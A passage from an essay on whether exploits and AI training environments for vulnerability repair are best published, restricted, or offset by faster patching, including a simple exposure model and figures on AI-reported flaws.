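Supporters of openness can argue that secrecy now does little to stop attackers, who have the patches and capable open models and can rebuild many of the withheld items cheaply. Secrecy hurts defenders more, because they need exploits and environments to test products, verify patches and check AI companies' claims, and small organisations cannot easily make their own. Luo and colleagues' results also suggest that public environments can help turn a weak open model into a useful repair tool, which a hospital or a volunteer could run without asking a foreign company for permission.

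The best reply is that small savings matter when attackers are in a hurry. Many machines are still unpatched in the first days after a fix. Even if an expert could rebuild an exploit, a finished copy lets people attack during that time who could not have built one or would not have paid to. A trained model is a greater risk, because its skill applies to flaws that nobody has found yet and its developers cannot recall it.

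### The case for restricting exploits and environments

People who favour restriction can accept that records and patches must be public and focus on the later steps of an attack, such as writing exploits. These steps are still hard even for models that can trigger almost every flaw in CyberGym, so publishing exploits, or tasks that teach models to write them, spreads the scarcer skill. Even a temporary restriction is worthwhile if it gives Glasswing's partners time to fix thousands of flaws before attackers have a similar model.

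But these limits mainly bind people who obey them. A research licence stops a cautious company from testing its own defences, but it doesn't stop a criminal. Hosted models are easier to control, but that control loses much of its value once an open model is good enough. It can also leave a victim without help during an attack. The case for restriction is strongest when the restriction is brief and applies to a finished exploit or an unusually capable model. It is much weaker for environments built from flaws that everybody could have patched years ago.

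### The case for faster patching

A third group would leave publication alone and shorten the time that machines stay vulnerable. A simple model shows why this is attractive. Suppose that each unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the fix every day, that the average wait is T days, and that attacks begin a days after the patch. The average machine is then exposed to attack for

T × e^(−a/T) days.

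With an average wait of 30 days before patching and attacks from day five, this gives 25.4 days of exposure. If withholding an exploit delays attacks by a week, exposure falls to 20.1 days. If administrators instead halve the average wait to 15 days, exposure falls to 10.7 days. Withholding would have to delay attacks by almost 26 days to have the same effect. Faster patching also protects against attackers who never needed the published exploit.

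The model doesn't account for how hard it is to halve the wait. Mozilla moved to roughly weekly updates, but it has paid staff and Firefox updates itself. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on, and some manufacturers no longer issue updates. Makers also have to check the flaws that AI reports and fix the real ones. In one set of open-source projects, Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. When Anthropic described the results, people had assessed 1,752 of them, less than a third, and confirmed 1,587 as real, whatever their severity.

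Installing every update immediately carries its own risk, because an attacker may have tampered with one. People who downloaded vsftpd 2.3.4 from the official site between about 30 June and 3 July 2011 got a copy with a backdoor, which they would have avoided by waiting a few days. Signed releases and a short trial on a few machines reduce this risk, but the trial uses up some of the time that faster patching was meant to save.
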